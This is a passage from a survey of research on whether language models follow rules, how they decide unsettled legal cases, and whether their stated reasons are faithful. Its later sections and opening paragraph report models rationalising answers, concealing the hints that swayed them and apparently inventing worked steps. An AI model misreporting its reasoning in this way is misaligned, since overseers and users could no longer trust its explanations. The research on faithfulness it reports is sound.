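This defence doesn't work for the written addition rule, because the prompt told Qwen3-32B to record every step, which gave it the equivalent of paper. Someone who forgets a carry while following the rule gets a wrong total. Qwen3-32B recorded wrong digits nearly everywhere and still gave the right total, so it must have found the total by some other method. It could add short numbers fairly reliably, but it did not follow the rule it was given. It may have made up the recorded steps to go with the answer.

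Limited memory is also a poor explanation for failure on a task that requires remembering almost nothing. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a list were positive. They told it to assume that they were, read from left to right and change the answer at the first negative number. A person could do this for a very long list without paper, though she might lose her place. The instructions improved the model's accuracy on short and medium lists, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Barman and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to write down the running answer after each number. These models handled longer lists than models trained only on the answers, but they too failed when the lists got long enough.

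Some failures don't fit either description well. Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to add numbers of up to 20 digits and tested it on slightly longer numbers. In one version, they marked each digit's position to show which column it belongs to. In another, they gave the model extra numerical information about each number and trained its internal activity to represent things like carries.

| Training | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
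|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Numerical information | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Column markers | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

With plain text, the model failed completely as soon as the numbers were one or two digits longer than in training. With column markers, it got a third of the longest sums right, although the markers only help it line up the digits and contain no information about how to add or carry. Part of the failure on plain text therefore came from difficulty in finding the digits to add, rather than from the lack of a general rule. The markers are an inductive bias in the sense used earlier, and Barman and colleagues conclude that the model's success on longer sums comes mostly from this bias rather than from the training examples.

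These results suggest that the smaller open models have procedures that work over a limited range, and that better memory or notation could extend some of them. They do not support a general claim that language models lack rules. The ARC-AGI scores don't show that frontier models would avoid all these failures, because nobody in these sources ran Barman's tests on those models. A system that can run code could avoid the arithmetic errors by writing a short program, but it would have to write the right one. Long tasks may still cause trouble. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays user complaints that the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 sometimes repeats the same steps in a loop, though the complaints don't show how often.

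The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a hospital's system has learned the right criteria for a diagnosis but sometimes misreads a number, a second check will catch many of its errors. A second check by the same system helps much less if it has learned the wrong criteria, because it will repeat the mistake.

### A rule that someone chose beforehand

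All these tests use settled cases, even when their surface form is new. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because they could specify the correct extension of each rule independently of the models.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle also has an answer that its designers intended, though the task seems more open because the solver has to find the rule. Like labelled examples, the pairs of grids fit more than one rule. In the example with the holes, they might also fit "match the number of holes, unless the shape is more than nine cells wide, in which case colour it black". People ignore such possibilities, as they ignore quus. A high score therefore shows that a model's inductive bias is close to people's, at least for small coloured grids. This similarity matters because people would find it hard to follow the reasons of a system whose bias favoured quite different rules. However, a model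 can produce a correct grid without using the intended rule, and researchers have used a related set of puzzles, ConceptARC, to compare models' answers with the rules they state.

The games also show the player when it has succeeded. If Astra misunderstands the patrols in the maze, it loses or fails to reach the next level, and it can try something else. ARC Prize says the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

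Suppose a hospital gave a language model the principle that a person is dead when the organism no longer functions as a whole, and asked about a patient whose brain has stopped working except for the hypothalamus. Barman and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether the model derives its verdict from the principle. But the model would also have to decide whether the hypothalamus's regulation of water balance is part of functioning as a whole. That is a choice about which relation to preserve, like the choice between crossing and shape in "bridge". In the word problems, Barman and colleagues had already made that choice by supplying the variables.

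## How do language models decide cases that people have not settled?

When a lawsuit depends on what an unclear word means, the judge has to choose which features of the case matter. In 2024, an American judge described asking chatbots for help.

### The trampoline case

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline for a family, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden "cap". After a child was injured and Snell was sued, he wanted his insurer to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. The trial court compared dictionary definitions and held that his work was not landscaping, so Snell appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court.

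Kevin Newsom, one of the appeal judges, also started with dictionaries but found no single criterion in them that settled what counts as landscaping. If landscaping had to involve natural things, it would exclude walkways and accent lights. If it had to be done for appearance, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement, which Newsom had once done and considered landscaping. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why and did not want to decide by instinct.

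One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It said the word refers to altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave paths, fences and water features as examples. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it said yes. Google's Bard gave a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one, limited to vegetation, that did not. Bard concluded that the matter was one of opinion, with "no right or wrong answer".

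Bard came closer than ChatGPT to treating the case as unsettled, although its narrow definition conflicted with its earlier answer to the general question, which listed patios and retaining walls. But a judge still has to decide whether the insurer must pay.

The court never decided what "landscaping" meant. It ruled instead on Snell's insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy and in which he had stated that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Newsom joined that ruling and described his experiment in a separate opinion, where he proposed chatbots as one aid among several. He thought in retrospect that only the general question had been appropriate, because a model is better suited to showing how people use a word than to applying it to particular facts. But the general answer still leaves much for people to decide. ChatGPT's definition seems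 to cover digging a swimming pool, for example, and someone would have to judge whether that is landscaping.

### What can stand in for a right answer?

We can't score the chatbots on Snell's trampoline, because the trial court answered no, ChatGPT answered yes, and the appeals court did not decide the question. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue more generally that no experiment can show whether such methods give correct results, because we have no independently known answers about legal meaning to check them against.

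Researchers have therefore tested models in other ways. They can ask a panel of people about the same case to see whether a model predicts current opinion, reword the question to see whether its answer depends on the facts or the phrasing, or compare its answer with a human decision it has not seen. A model could do well on all of these tests without having a good reason for any verdict, but a court would have little reason to consult a model that did badly on them.

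### Polling people about insurance

At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Newsom thought surveys impractical for courts. Because language models learn from hundreds of billions of words by all sorts of writers, he hoped they could predict how people use words.

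Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Prompting from the bench*, using an existing survey of 138 invented disputes based on real insurance policies. In one dispute, a policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages the driver's satellite navigation system. More than 1,300 native English speakers had been asked whether such losses were covered, and could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Each dispute received about 30 judgements.

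Purushothama and colleagues gave the disputes to GPT-4 and 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the share of people who thought the loss was covered. GPT-4 came closest, with an $R^2$ of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect fit. With the cut-off that best fit the survey answers, its probabilities matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Several smaller models' probabilities barely changed from one dispute to another, and three models gave the same answer to all 138.

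One dispute concerns Belinda, who fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures. The tub cracks and paint damages her walls. Her policy covers "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". The prompt may have contributed, because its question was how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub fits that description well enough, and the more obvious doubt is whether paint counts as water.

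People disagree about how good these scores are. Martínez studied disputes that American courts had already decided and found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. He concluded that models can track lay opinion at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues consider their own numbers broadly compatible with his, but think judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when.

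A majority is also a poor standard for unsettled cases, which matter most here. Suppose 55% of the population would call a loss covered. A random panel of 30 would still have a majority for "not covered" about 23% of the time, so a model that correctly predicted the population's view could be marked wrong. Agreement with the majority is most informative in settled cases, where people mostly agree. A model's probabilities can be more informative in unsettled cases, because a probability near 50% could correctly indicate that opinion is divided. A judge could learn from such a probability that the case is unsettled, but not how to decide it.

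### The same question in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues also asked about each dispute in nine ways, without changing the facts or the policy. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no" or offered lettered options. Others asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with the statement that she was covered.

Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes under nine different wordings. The verdict was the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, but it gave the same verdict in at least eight wordings for only 68 of the 138 disputes. Changing "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" moved the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and by 46 points for the version trained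 to follow instructions.

The smallest models' answers may not have depended on the content of the disputes. A model that always answered "yes", or "A" when the options had letters, would produce five verdicts of "covered" and four of "not covered" for every dispute. The smallest instruction-trained Llama split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes.

Other researchers found similar instability with other methods. Jonathan Choi tested models on about 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the wording often affected the answers. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*, Brandon Waldon, Nathan Schneider and colleagues took Newsom's queries about "landscaping" and, from a later case, "physically restrained", and deliberately edited them until a model gave the opposite judgement. This shows that a lawyer could look for a wording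 that favoured her client, though not how often ordinary wording would change an answer. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the hope that language models will reduce the role of judges' subjective choices. If the answer depends on how the question is worded, whoever writes the question still makes a subjective choice that can affect the answer.

Newsom had expected some of this. He replied that judges can also pick the dictionary definition that suits them, and recommended that they try several prompts and models and publish all the results. Publishing everything makes it harder to hide a selective search. But if the prompts split evenly between two answers, a judge still needs a reason to choose one.

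Another reply is that some wordings are hard for anyone, such as "Do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" This explains only part of the problem, because when Purushothama and colleagues left out the four wordings that most often produced odd verdicts, models still gave the same verdict on all the others in only 33% of cases. However, the survey asked people the question in only one form, so we do not know how much other wordings would have changed their verdicts. Wording probably influences people too when a case is close.

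The models have improved. Petersen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 and found that, with reasoning mode on, it was fairly robust to rewording but still did not closely match people's judgements. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly summarises the research, reporting that the best models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but still sometimes answer a yes-or-no question implausibly. Prompt sensitivity may therefore be temporary. A stable answer is easier to examine and criticise, but it can be consistently wrong, and in an unsettled case it can consistently favour one side without giving a reason to do so.

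### When may someone break the rule?

Researchers still use Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, with skateboards as the test case in *Speaking of Language* and an ambulance in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026). Like Fuller's truck, an ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but most people would presumably let one in to reach an injured visitor. A model's "yes" to "Is an ambulance a vehicle?" therefore does not settle whether the ambulance may enter.

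*When to Make Exceptions* (2022), an early experiment by Jin, Levine and colleagues, compared language models' verdicts with people's on stories written for the study, in which someone breaks a rule. Some of the rules were familiar, such as the rule against cutting in line, and others were new. In one story, a summer camp forbids children to jump into the pool with a big splash, because the water could ruin artwork in a nearby tent. A child who is being chased by a bee does it anyway. The rule is specific to the camp, so a model is unlikely to have read a verdict on this case, though it may have read about many other emergencies.

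The models of the time did not predict people's verdicts very well. Jin and colleagues improved the predictions by having a model first answer questions about what the rule was for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. This method scored 6.2 percentage points higher than existing models on F1, a measure that reflects both false alarms and misses. Part of the improvement came from the researchers themselves, who had used moral psychology to work out which considerations mattered and had put them in the prompt.

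More recently, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments that separate a rule's wording from its purpose, using a rule against wearing shoes indoors that is meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots breaks the rule and defeats its purpose, while a visitor with clean bare feet does neither. Someone in brand new shoes breaks the rule without defeating its purpose, and someone with muddy bare feet would defeat the purpose without breaking the rule. When researchers repeated some of these experiments with language models, the models' verdicts correlated very highly with people's. Current models can evidently predict how people treat such conflicts, at least in everyday cases where people's responses follow a fairly stable pattern.

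The models' answers also varied less than people's. Newsom, drawing on earlier research, suggested asking a model the same question many times and reporting how often it gives each answer. But if 20 people split 12 to 8 about the new shoes, a model asked 20 times might still give the majority's answer every time. A judge who treated those answers as a poll would think that the case was settled.

### Precedent and sympathy

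Judges also have to decide how much weight to give earlier decisions. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had carried out on 31 American federal judges. Each participant decided an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. This produced four versions of the case, which let them estimate the effect of each factor separately.

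The human judges responded to sympathy but not much to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that it was a "formalist" judge, meaning one that follows the legal rules and ignores other considerations.

Posner described further experiments in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One was about choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, whereas the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without error. Posner doubted that this made the models better judges, and asked whether anyone would want law students, who tend to be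 similarly rigid, to be judges. He attributed the models' behaviour partly to their training on the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges publish, which leaves out much of what influences their decisions.

The choice-of-law case was settled in the relevant respect, since Posner and his colleagues could identify errors. The war crimes case is harder to interpret. An attractive personality seems irrelevant to whether someone committed a war crime, so GPT-4o may have avoided a bias. But a judge sometimes feels sympathy because she has noticed something the rule ought to take into account, and then ignoring her sympathy would be a loss.

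We could distinguish the two by varying a fact that even opponents accept as a relevant reason to depart from precedent. For example, we could give a model the 1958 Arkansas decision together with medical evidence about how a ventilator affects the connection between breathing and brain function. If the evidence made no difference to its verdict, its formalism would be a serious limitation. Departing from the precedent whenever a case contained impressive medical language would be no better. The experiments on shoes suggest that models can respond to purposes as well as text, so GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy does not show that it would ignore a better reason.

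### Hiding a decision that people made

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a clause, and described a dispute that the clause would resolve. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four predictions of what the clause provided. The hidden clause supplied the correct answer.

One dispute concerned a booking agency's commission for a concert it had arranged for a rapper, who had to cancel after he slipped and hurt himself. The hidden clause in the contract entitled the agency to its commission even if the concert did not take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Another section stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, so the remaining text contained a strong clue to the hidden clause. The other two disputes concerned a lawyer's fee after a client had settled his case alone, and bottles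 that a manufacturer had produced based on a customer's forecast.

| Reader | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six language models | 88% |
| The same models without the contract text | 68% |

In the last row, the models did well with only a title and a description of the dispute. When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract, the models' accuracy did not fall on the fee and the bottles, presumably because those clauses were typical of their kind. It fell almost to chance on the concert, where the agreement was unusual and the models had used its text.

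Arbel and Hoffman then repeated the test on 119 recent commercial contracts, and the models were right 87% of the time. They had another model sort the hidden clauses into those that followed the usual legal or market arrangement and those that departed from it. Accuracy was 93.6% on the usual clauses and 59.8% on the unusual ones. According to Arbel and Hoffman, a model that only recited the standard clause would have scored close to zero on the unusual ones, so 59.8% is good evidence that the models used other parts of the contract.

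The descriptions of the disputes may also have helped. In a separate set of 60 contracts, models correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about who should win from the description alone, where guessing gives 50%. Reading the contract raised this only to 82%. In a larger set, on disputes that models often got wrong without the contract, reading it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than guessing.

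The models also tended to err in favour of convention. All six got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong, and each of those contracts contained a clause that reversed a standard arrangement. One such clause let a company pass on its licence to anyone without asking the licensor. On two of the five contracts, all six models chose the same wrong answer. A judge who consulted several models, as Newsom recommended, could therefore get the same wrong answer from all of them.

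Lawyers made a similar mistake about the bottles, and members of the public did better than they did. Most of the lawyers who got the question wrong assumed that the customer would have to pay only for bottles it had ordered with a signed purchase order. That arrangement is sensible and common, but the parties had agreed to something else, so experience with other contracts did not help in this case.

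These hidden clauses cover points the parties had already settled in writing, so the models had to recover an answer rather than supply one. Arbel and Hoffman argue that terms the parties never wrote are probably similar to the terms they did write, because the parts of a contract depend on one another. For example, the price partly reflects who bears which risks. But they admit that the gaps people take to court may be different, because they may concern events that nobody foresaw or points on which the parties never agreed. A model might still predict what the parties would have said about an unforeseen event, but there may be nothing to predict if they never agreed on the point.

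### Testing models against later decisions

Newsom wished for a way to limit a query to a particular period, because courts usually interpret a text by the meaning its words had when it was adopted. A model trained only on texts from before a certain year would make this possible. It would also allow a more direct test of whether a model can extend a concept in a way that people later accepted.

Suppose researchers trained a model only on texts written before 1968 and gave it the hospital records of a brain-dead patient on a ventilator. If the model repeated the law of the time, it would answer "alive". If it answered "dead", and explained that the heartbeat had mattered because it showed that blood was still reaching the brain, it would have reached the Harvard committee's extension of "dead" and the best argument for it without being trained on either. This would be much stronger evidence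 of rational extension than the same answer from a current model, whose training data include the committee's report and sixty years of commentary on it.

The researchers would have to word the question carefully, because "Is a person dead if the brain has permanently stopped but a machine keeps the heart beating?" already includes the two features that later turned out to matter. The committee had to pick those features out of everything that was known about such patients. A fairer prompt would give the model the patients' full records and leave it to identify what was unusual.

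Knowledge from after the cutoff can also leak into the training data. An edition of an old book may have a modern introduction, and an archive may give a document the wrong date. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of conversation before it will answer questions, and if people today write those examples, their concepts may come with them. If a model has learned a share $q$ of the later decisions in this way and guesses the rest between two answers, its expected score is

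$$q+\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{1+q}{2}.$$

A model that had seen 40% of the decisions would score 70% without any ability to extend a concept. Researchers can look for leaks by asking the model about later events, such as who won the 1968 presidential election. A correct answer would reveal a leak, but a wrong answer wouldn't rule out other leaks.

Telling a current model to pretend it is 1967 would not be enough, because its parameters would still contain everything it learned from later texts. Betley's model trained on old bird names presumably kept its modern knowledge too.

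Researchers can run a weaker version of the test on current models by using decisions made after their training ended. Most of Arbel and Hoffman's 119 contracts qualify, because parties filed 112 of them after August 2025, when training for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended. The two models scored 91.1% and 88.4% on those 112, so they can't have done well by remembering the documents. Arbel and Hoffman add that these scores equal each model's overall rate, but this is weak evidence that earlier exposure made no difference, because the same 112 contracts make up almost all of the full set.

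A new contract may also contain clauses that appear many times in a model's training data in nearly the same form, because lawyers reuse templates. The models did best on promissory notes (98%), which are highly standardised, and worst on promises to cover another party's losses (61%), which people negotiate more individually. Court rulings pose a similar problem. Even if a ruling came after a model's training cutoff, the training data may include the lower courts' decisions and both sides' arguments, which can make the result easy to guess.

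Even without leaks, agreement with a later decision would not prove that an extension was right. In August 2006 a committee of the International Astronomical Union proposed a definition of "planet" that would have given the solar system twelve planets, including Pluto. About a week later the Union's members voted for a different definition, which left eight planets and excluded Pluto. A model trained on texts from before that month might have given excellent reasons for the first definition and still scored zero for agreement with the vote. It would have needed information about astronomers' opinions as well as about planets to predict the result.

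A single historical case would therefore tell us little. With 20 independent decisions that could each go either of two ways, a guesser would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be worth explaining. But if most of the decisions continued existing practice, a model that always favoured existing practice would do well. Cases in which people departed from it are more informative, like the contracts with unusual clauses in Arbel and Hoffman's test. The researchers would also have to include cases in which someone proposed a departure and people rejected it, or a model could do well by always favouring change.

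### Extending a concept or reporting an average?

Language models learn to predict what people have written, so the simplest explanation of any verdict is that it resembles what people usually write about such cases. Sometimes this is what a user wants, as when a judge looks for the ordinary meaning of a word. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, proponents of using models this way describe the method as approximating a "majoritarian" reading.

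But what people say about a word can differ from how they use it. Purushothama and colleagues think models probably draw on what people say about language, for example in dictionaries and online forums, more than on ordinary uses of the words. ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" does read like a dictionary entry. An answer that reflects average usage can also leave out a minority's usage. When Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described a sled and did not mention the knitted cap that the word also means in parts of the American South and Midwest.

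Some concepts are not just about averages. Lawyers disagree about whether the "reasonable person" of negligence law describes how people behave or how a community thinks they should. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) cites the legal scholar Kevin Tobia's view that reasonableness is "partly statistical and partly prescriptive". If most drivers started reading messages at the wheel, doing so would become normal, but few people would think it had become reasonable. A model could report that opinion if people had already written about it. To judge a new kind of behaviour that nobody had discussed, it would have to work out what the standard required.

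The unusual contracts are the best evidence that models can do more than report an average. Even when the missing clause reversed the standard arrangement, the models identified it more often than not. To do this, they had to use the rest of the document, much as Dworkin's novelist has to write a chapter that fits the earlier ones. They seem to combine what is usual with what the text implies, and to give too much weight to what is usual. This result falls well short of showing that they can extend a concept for good reasons, because the test measured whether they found the clause the parties had chosen, not whether that choice was justified.

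When people are evenly divided, their average judgement favours neither verdict. A model that still answers "covered" every time must be relying on something else, perhaps a tendency to say yes, a phrase in the prompt, a convention from similar cases, or a relevant difference between the two sides' arguments. Researchers cannot tell which from the answer alone. They could begin to find out by keeping the wording fixed and changing one fact at a time, for instance by filling Belinda's bathtub with very dilute paint, then with coloured water, and recording where the verdict changes. They could then check whether the reason the model gave for its first verdict predicts that point.

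## Do the reasons a system gives explain its decision?

Suppose a model classifies the damage to Belinda's walls as not covered by her insurance, and gives as its reason that paint is not water. That is a decent reason, but something else may have produced the verdict, such as the position of "not covered" as the first option in the prompt. Someone who says the verdict was "justified afterwards" might mean only that a good reason for it exists, whoever finds it, or they might mean that the model gave the verdict because of that reason.

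Epistemologists make the same distinction about beliefs. Someone's belief has propositional justification if she has good reasons for it, and doxastic justification if she holds it because of those reasons. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt, but votes to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face, has only propositional justification. The Harvard committee could have been in a similar position. Its remark about why a stopped heart had been a good sign of death would support the new criterion even if the members adopted it because of the shortage of beds and organs.

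An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. A faithful explanation can still give a bad reason, as it would if the juror admitted her dislike.

### Skill without a rationale

A classifier that returns only a label gives no reason. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) adapts the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of know-how to such systems. Ryle's example was a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but can't state any rules for doing so. We check know-how by asking for a performance, but knowledge with a rationale also needs an explanation that connects it to other things people know. A judge, for example, has to give a clear argument for her verdict because an appeal court may examine it. The paper concludes that deep networks have know-how but generally lack a rationale, because people cannot understand a calculation with millions of parameters.

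The paper uses an example from Leibniz to show what a rationale adds. The peoples of the ancient world had always seen day turn to night and back within 24 hours, but this rule fails in the Arctic, where none of them lived. More observations from the same places would not have revealed the exception. Astronomy explains why the rule usually holds, and therefore where it fails. Similarly, a heartbeat was a reliable sign of life until there were ventilators. A classifier may need only know-how for settled cases, but in an unsettled case people have to ask why the old signs worked.

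Cameron Buckner has answered complaints that networks are opaque by arguing that human decisions are opaque too. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* accepts this for skills like recognising a face, but not for a judge's decision. It also describes a network whose workings people partly figured out. Deep Patient predicted illnesses from medical records but did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests did not distinguish the patients who would develop it. The network therefore seemed to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which may explain its predictions but not why a patient is ill.

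Language models can state reasons for their decisions, so researchers can compare the two. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), models saw texts labelled by a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and had to state the rule. GPT-3 stated it correctly 7% of the time, and GPT-4 72%.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group gave three models 480 grid puzzles from ConceptARC, asked for the transformed grid and the rule behind it, and scored the two separately (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). ConceptARC puzzles resemble those of ARC-AGI but are easier for people. The models received each grid as an array of digits from 0 to 9 that stood for colours. The human participants, from an earlier study, saw coloured pictures.

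The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. Intended rules used the concept the puzzle was about, unintended rules fitted all the examples but used something else, and incorrect rules did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4's rule instead took the values that occurred least often, sorted them by their digits and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right grid, although the digits were arbitrary codes.

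The table shows the rules that accompanied right answers, when the models received digits and could run code.

| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

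About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is about 9% if we leave out rules that the researchers could not classify. People might also have used the digits if they had seen them, but nobody has tested this.

An unintended rule fits every example as well as the intended one does, so it is not a mistake. But anyone who saw only Claude's correct grid would expect Claude to handle the next puzzle about middles, and its rule could easily fail there.

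Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid followed from its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked in each setting, whether or not the grid was right. The rules were therefore probably related to the grids. This doesn't prove that the rules produced the grids, because the models wrote both after private reasoning that could have produced each of them.

Counting right answers can also underestimate what a model has understood. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures instead of digits, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, often because it misread the picture.

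### One rule in several uses

Two follow-ups test newer models by asking for more than one application of each rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave 400 ARC puzzles to five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to write a program for its rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five other exercises for only 21% to 58%. Some of this drop comes from requiring five passes together, because a model with an independent 90% chance on each exercise would pass all five only 59% of the time.

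When a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another exercise, that answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. But low agreement is almost inevitable, because an answer that breaks the true rule must disagree with any program that implements that rule. Each exercise also took place in a new conversation, where the model could not see its program, so it may have inferred a different rule the second time. The result does show that faulty programs don't explain most of the mistakes.

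Repeated testing gives clearer evidence of whether a model has the rule. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five exercises and gave it ten new versions of the exercises for each puzzle. It failed at least one version for 15 of the puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, got at least one grid right in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in 23.17%. A single right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has the rule, even if the model also states the rule correctly. Some of the failures may be slips in applying a rule the model has, as can happen with long sums.

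### Planting a hint

In the puzzles, researchers can compare a stated rule with a grid, but for most questions they need another way to find out what influenced an answer. The usual method is to ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and see whether it switches to that option. If it does, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

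Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often followed these cues and wrote step-by-step reasoning that supported the answer. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

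Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Anthropic's study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found lower rates, which Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for exploiting hints, the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

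Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models released up to early 2026. Across 498 multiple-choice questions, the rate at which models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for an earlier answer that the prompt attributed to the model itself. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the private chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but the gap may also arise because the final answers are short.

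These rates depend on how researchers count. Suppose adding a hint moves 200 of 1,000 answers to the suggested option, but an irrelevant change to the prompt would have moved 40 of them there anyway. If 60 explanations acknowledge the hint, the rate is 30% of all the changes but 37.5% of the roughly 160 that the hint caused. Researchers also have to decide whether "the professor suggests C, but let me check" counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young classified explanations in the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap between 39% and 59% for DeepSeek-R1 may therefore come partly from differences in method.

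Researchers can also plant the influence in a model's own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserted reasoning reliably changed models' answers, but that models often didn't mention it when explaining their answers, especially if it was extreme. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also rationalised biased answers to ordinary questions with no planted cue, though reasoning models did so less.

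The hint experiments mostly use questions with right answers, but the faithfulness score depends only on whether the hint changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint. The same method could therefore test a model's explanation where existing use doesn't settle the answer, such as its verdict on whether a brain-dead patient is dead.

### People defend choices they did not make

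People also misreport what influenced them. In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers chose them, so position had a strong effect. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it.

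In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% if we include swaps they later said they had noticed. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected, such as liking earrings that the woman they had chosen was not wearing.

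The same thing can happen with moral principles. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people rate statements on a questionnaire, then secretly reversed two of the statements. When asked to explain their ratings, 53% of the participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

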